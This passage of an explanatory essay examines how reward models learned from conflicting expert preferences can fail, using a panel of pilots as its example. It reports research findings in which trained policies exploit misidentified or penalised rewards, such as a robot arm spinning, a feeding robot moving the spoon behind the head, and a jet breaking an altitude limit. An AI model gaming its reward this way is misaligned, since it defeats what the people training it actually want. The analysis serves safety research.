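The Borda count can pass over an option that beats every other one head to head, as brisk does here, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this as a known failing. But moderate would be a sensible choice if all these pilots had to share one controller, because every pilot ranks it first or second, while 45 per cent rank brisk last.

This choice also depends on which chases are in the set and how often the engineer asks about each pair, neither of which the pilots voted on. Without the gentle chase, brisk would win by 55 to 45. Brisk would also come first if the engineer asked about brisk and moderate more than 4.5 times as often as about each of the other pairs. Real projects do ask about some pairs more often than others, as the powerloop program did.

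Pilots can also exploit the rule, as Siththaranjan and colleagues warn. If more than 35 per cent of the panel are pilots who like brisk but falsely claim to prefer gentle to moderate, moderate drops below 1.10 wins and brisk comes first.

The labels also don't show how strongly people hold their preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot for college applicants whose mostly well-off users would slightly prefer not to read about a grant for poorer students. The chatbot learns to leave the grant out, which badly hurts the few who need it. A chatbot trained on numerical ratings of usefulness would mention the grant, because its reward would reflect the average benefit. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover that average from comparisons alone, however many there are. Comparisons do give the right order if individual differences from the average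 are independent and follow the same distribution for every option. That seems unlikely for a panel on which nearly half the pilots object to one particular style.

### When an average is unsafe

Moderate was a real flight that every pilot had watched, but a program trained on pooled labels may combine parts of two good styles into a style no pilot would fly.

Just before touchdown, a pilot raises the nose to slow the descent. One pilot does this late and firmly, another does it early and gently, and both land well. Suppose we can describe a pilot's taste well enough by giving one point for each choice that pilot approves of.

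| Landing | First pilot's reward | Second pilot's reward | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late and firm: sound | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Early and gentle: sound | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Late and gentle: hits the runway hard | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Early and firm: climbs again and loses speed | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A program trained on either pilot's reward alone learns a sound landing. Averaging the two rewards gives all four landings the same score, so training doesn't steer the program away from the bad ones. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this effect more generally, saying that contradictory rewards cancel out when a program averages them and leave it nothing to learn from.

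A more flexible reward model could score combinations of timing and force, but it would still need labels on the bad landings, which both pilots would reject. The risk of rewarding those landings is greatest when the model is simple or the recordings contain only competent flying.

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) reports a similar failure in simulation. Some judges wanted a robot to go to one place and others to another, and a single reward model averaged the two goals into an inaccurate reward. When one group was larger, the model fit only that group's preferences.

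### A separate reward for each expert

Learning a separate reward for each pilot would address the disagreement, but it multiplies the hours of labelling. In *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026) reduce the labelling by identifying what a crowd's disagreements have in common.

The program summarises each trajectory as a list of numbers. For every label, it subtracts the rejected trajectory's list from the preferred one's, then finds the few directions in which these differences vary most. On a motorway, one direction might correspond to speed and another to keeping right. A new user answers a few questions, and the program weights the directions according to how well each explains the answers. Only one of the program's two versions has access to which judge gave each label in the crowd's data.

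The researchers tested this on simulated users who each wanted only one thing, such as high speed on a motorway. In the kitchen tasks, each user wanted a robot arm to do a different job, such as opening the microwave or moving the kettle. Variational preference learning, an earlier method, also needs a record of who gave each label.

| Task and measure | One pooled reward | Variational preference learning | New method, judges known | New method, judges unknown |
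|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway, answers predicted | 70.2% | 66.7% | 84.9% | 78.7% |
| Reaching for a target, answers predicted | 54.7% | 52.0% | 93.0% | 93.5% |
| Kitchen with two jobs, answers predicted | 50.0% | 50.4% | 100% | 90.4% |
| Kitchen with two jobs, success | 27.4% | 36.3% | 83.4% | 33.4% |
| Kitchen with four jobs, answers predicted | 55.3% | 51.7% | 78.4% | 72.2% |
| Kitchen with four jobs, success | 0% | 10.3% | 66.1% | 4.6% |

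The pooled reward did no better than chance on two conflicting kitchen jobs. When the data did not identify the judges, the new method predicted 90 per cent of a user's answers in that task, but the robot did the right job only a third of the time. An engineer who collects labels from several pilots should therefore record who gave each one. In the motorway task, the trained policies' scores varied so much between users and runs that the differences between methods mean little.

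Separate rewards suit a product that can behave differently for each user. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving* (2025) trains a single driving policy that takes the passenger's weights as an input. Raising the comfort weight lowered average jerk, and raising the aggressiveness weight increased both jerk and acceleration. *Drive My Way* (2026) adapts a driving model to individual drivers, so more cautious drivers get longer gaps and gentler acceleration. But an airline can't give the two pilots in one cockpit different autopilots, and a scoring system for trainees needs one standard. There, separate rewards show where the experts differ, but someone still has to choose between them.

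### Several rewards in one model

*PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used labels from real people instead of simulated ones. Its reward model combines the scores of four smaller models, weighting them differently for each trajectory. On simulated running and walking tasks, with labels from 100 people, policies trained on the combined score averaged 84.3 on a standard scale, compared with 77.4 for the same design with one model. When only ten people supplied the same total number of labels, the difference was negligible.

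The blend did not help when people's labels hardly conflicted. On one such task, closing a window, it succeeded 73.8 per cent of the time, compared with 74.4 per cent for the single model and 75.4 per cent for a much simpler reward model that scored each step separately.

Yuan and colleagues interpret the gains as a sign that the smaller models specialise in different standards, such as a steady gait or forward progress. However, the blend depends only on the trajectory, not on who is judging, so two people who disagree about the same pair still get the same scores. If the blend could fit any score, the Borda result would apply to it as it does to a single model. The benchmark also measures success by each task's built-in goal. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the blend handles messy labels better, but not that it serves people with conflicting tastes.

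Conflicting standards can also undermine methods for choosing which questions to ask. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) presents a method that picks informative pairs for a single judge to compare. Picking pairs this way did not help when the researchers tried it on crowd labels, and they suspect that the crowd held several distinct standards.

### A range of scores instead of one

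Siththaranjan and colleagues propose giving each option a range of possible scores. In one version, the model learns an average score and a spread for each option, and predicts choices with the same formula that the drone researchers used. The spread here represents differences between judges or objectives, which more labels can't remove, whereas in the drone work it represented the networks' uncertainty, which more labels could reduce.

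In a small simulation, each option was a number from 0 to 1. Options below 0.8 were worth their own number, and the rest were worth either double their number or nothing, with equal chance, so every option's average value was its own number. Ordinary preference learning closely followed the Borda count rather than these averages, and the Borda count ranks the option at 0.9 level with the one at 0.4. The new method gave the options above 0.8 a wide spread of possible values, which correctly showed where the hidden context mattered.

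They then used a public set of comparisons between chatbot replies. In half of the pairs, people had chosen the more helpful reply, and in the other half, the less harmful one. The researchers tested the reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

| Reward model | Preferred the harmful reply | Agreed with people on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
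| Harmlessness labels only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, range of scores, judged by the average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both, range of scores, judged by the bottom 1 per cent | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Learning a range did not help until the researchers judged each reply by its low end. A reply that is helpful but harmful has a wide range, so its low end is poor. The researchers could also detect the conflict from the range, without a record of which question each person had answered. The visible features explained 89 per cent of the variation in scores for the helpfulness labels and 77 per cent for the harmlessness labels, but only 53 per cent for the two sets combined. An engineer could run the same check on pooled labels from pilots.

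Using the low end gives any sizeable group something like a veto. On the panel of pilots, it would count against the brisk chase, which 45 per cent rank last. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) similarly reduces the reward wherever judges disagree. This caution makes sense if some pilots have noticed a danger, but it produces bland flying if they only differ in taste, and we can't tell which is the case from the spread alone.

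*Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) keeps several solutions instead, discarding one only if another is better for some group and no worse for any other. For the panel, this would remove gentle, because every pilot prefers moderate, but the panel would still have to choose between brisk and moderate.

### An explicit rule for the panel

If somebody has to choose, the panel can at least agree on a rule beforehand. A majority vote selects brisk. A rule that protects the worst-served group selects moderate, which nobody ranks below second. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites similar protective methods for chatbots, but warns that even these may reduce several acceptable answers to one. A stated rule also requires the engineer to record who gave each label, and the losing side may reject the result. But an inspector can read and challenge a stated rule more easily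 than one that is a side effect of the fitting.

Some methods contain a rule of this kind without presenting it as a vote. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) assumes that there is one true reward and that some experts report it badly. Its program multiplies the difference in return by a trust value for each expert. It ignores an expert whose value is near zero and reverses the answers of an expert whose value is negative.

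In simulations with three reliable experts and one reversed expert, who favoured the worse option except for random slips, the method found the true reward in all 200 runs. With one reliable expert and three reversed ones, it never did. In tests with ten experts, it succeeded about 99 per cent of the time when the reliable ones outnumbered the reversed ones, and about half the time when the two were equal. Hosseini and colleagues call this "a majority rule rather than a correctness guarantee".

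Reversing a person's answers is useful against sabotage or a misread instruction, but it could badly misrepresent a difference in taste. If six pilots prefer brisk flights and four prefer gentle ones, the program may reverse the four pilots' answers and treat them as further support for brisk flying, in which case those four would do better to give no labels.

### Limits outside the learned reward

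Pilots who disagree about style may still agree on a minimum height. An engineer can keep such a limit out of the labels and enforce it directly, which seems wise because a program trained on a learned reward still broke the altitude limit in the jet chase. Fixed limits matter even more with separate rewards, since the aggressive racing style that Muslimani and colleagues taught from preferences had almost no penalty for collisions. *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (2026) makes a similar division for a mobile robot, treating reaching the goal without a collision as a general objective and the user's preferences as adjustable weights. However, the robot still learns collision avoidance as an objective rather than having it enforced as a limit.

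A limit protects only against dangers someone has foreseen. A maximum vertical speed at touchdown would rule out the late, gentle landing, but not necessarily the early, firm one that runs out of speed. Pilots may also disagree about the limit. If cautious pilots set the maximum g-force low enough, they ban the brisk style without comparing it with their own.

### Fitting the labels for the wrong reason

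Even a panel that agrees completely can produce a bad reward. Suppose every pilot prefers smooth flights, and the smooth flights in the recordings are also the slow ones. A reward model can predict all the labels from speed alone. A policy trained on that reward may fly the jet slower and slower until it stalls. This is causal confusion, which also kept Bewley and Lecue's simulated car in its corridor.

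Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied preference-based reward learning under favorable conditions. They gave neural networks 52,326 error-free synthetic labels for each of three simulated robot tasks, along with all the information needed to work out the true reward. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true one.

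| Task | Test labels predicted | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In most of the feeding recordings, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The network learned to reward a smaller signed difference between the positions of the spoon and mouth, when it should have rewarded a smaller distance. The two agree in front of the face, but the signed difference keeps falling as the spoon passes the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head. In the reaching task, fast movement had been weakly correlated with high reward, and the robot learned to fold its arm and spin.

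The test labels didn't expose these faults because they came from the same kind of recordings as the training labels. Training a policy then pushed the robot into situations the recordings didn't cover, where the false clue still earned reward. In all three tasks, the learned reward scored the bad policy trained on it higher than the good one. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to approve a reward because it predicts pilots' choices well.

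When Tien and colleagues hid the food's position from the reward model, the robot's success at feeding fell from 97.3 to 4.0 per cent in that test, because it brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy trained on the true reward with the same information hidden still succeeded 99 per cent of the time. So the features that are enough to fly a manoeuvre may not be enough to learn what pilots like about it. Extra features can also do harm, since removing irrelevant ones greatly improved performance on the reaching task.

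Imperfect judges also led to much worse policies. With some kinds of imperfect judge, the reward models predicted test labels at least as well as those trained on perfect answers, so test accuracy did not reveal the problem. Tien and colleagues tested simulated mistakes and biases, not conflicting standards. But a reward model built around a single standard treats a second pilot's different taste as error, so disagreement among experts may make causal confusion more likely.

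Penalising the robot for leaving the recorded situations did not work, because it found ways to exploit the penalty too. In the traffic simulation, by contrast, a well-chosen penalty for unusual driving prevented the blocked ramp. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, instead ask for new labels where the model is uncertain. They also use the rule that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. A panel of pilots can break this rule even if each pilot follows it. If a third of the pilots rank three flights A, B, C from best to worst, another third B, C, A and the rest C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds B to C and two thirds C to A.

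Another remedy is to ask judges for their reasons. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) had a simulated robot arm handle the larger of two cubes. In the training examples for picking up a cube, the larger one was always red. An ordinary reward model correctly predicted 98 per cent of new labels when the colours stayed the same, but only 54 per cent when the researchers swapped the colours. They then attached the reason "the cube is larger" to each label, and trained the model so that the part of its trajectory description matching the reason accounted for the preference. Accuracy after the swap rose to 82 per cent, and was still 78 per cent when only a quarter of the labels had reasons.

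These reasons were always true, because the researchers generated them along with the labels. Pilots' reasons may be less reliable, since much of their knowledge is tacit and they may be justifying a gut feeling. If a pilot disliked a lurch but blamed the speed, the stated reason would direct the reward model to the wrong feature.
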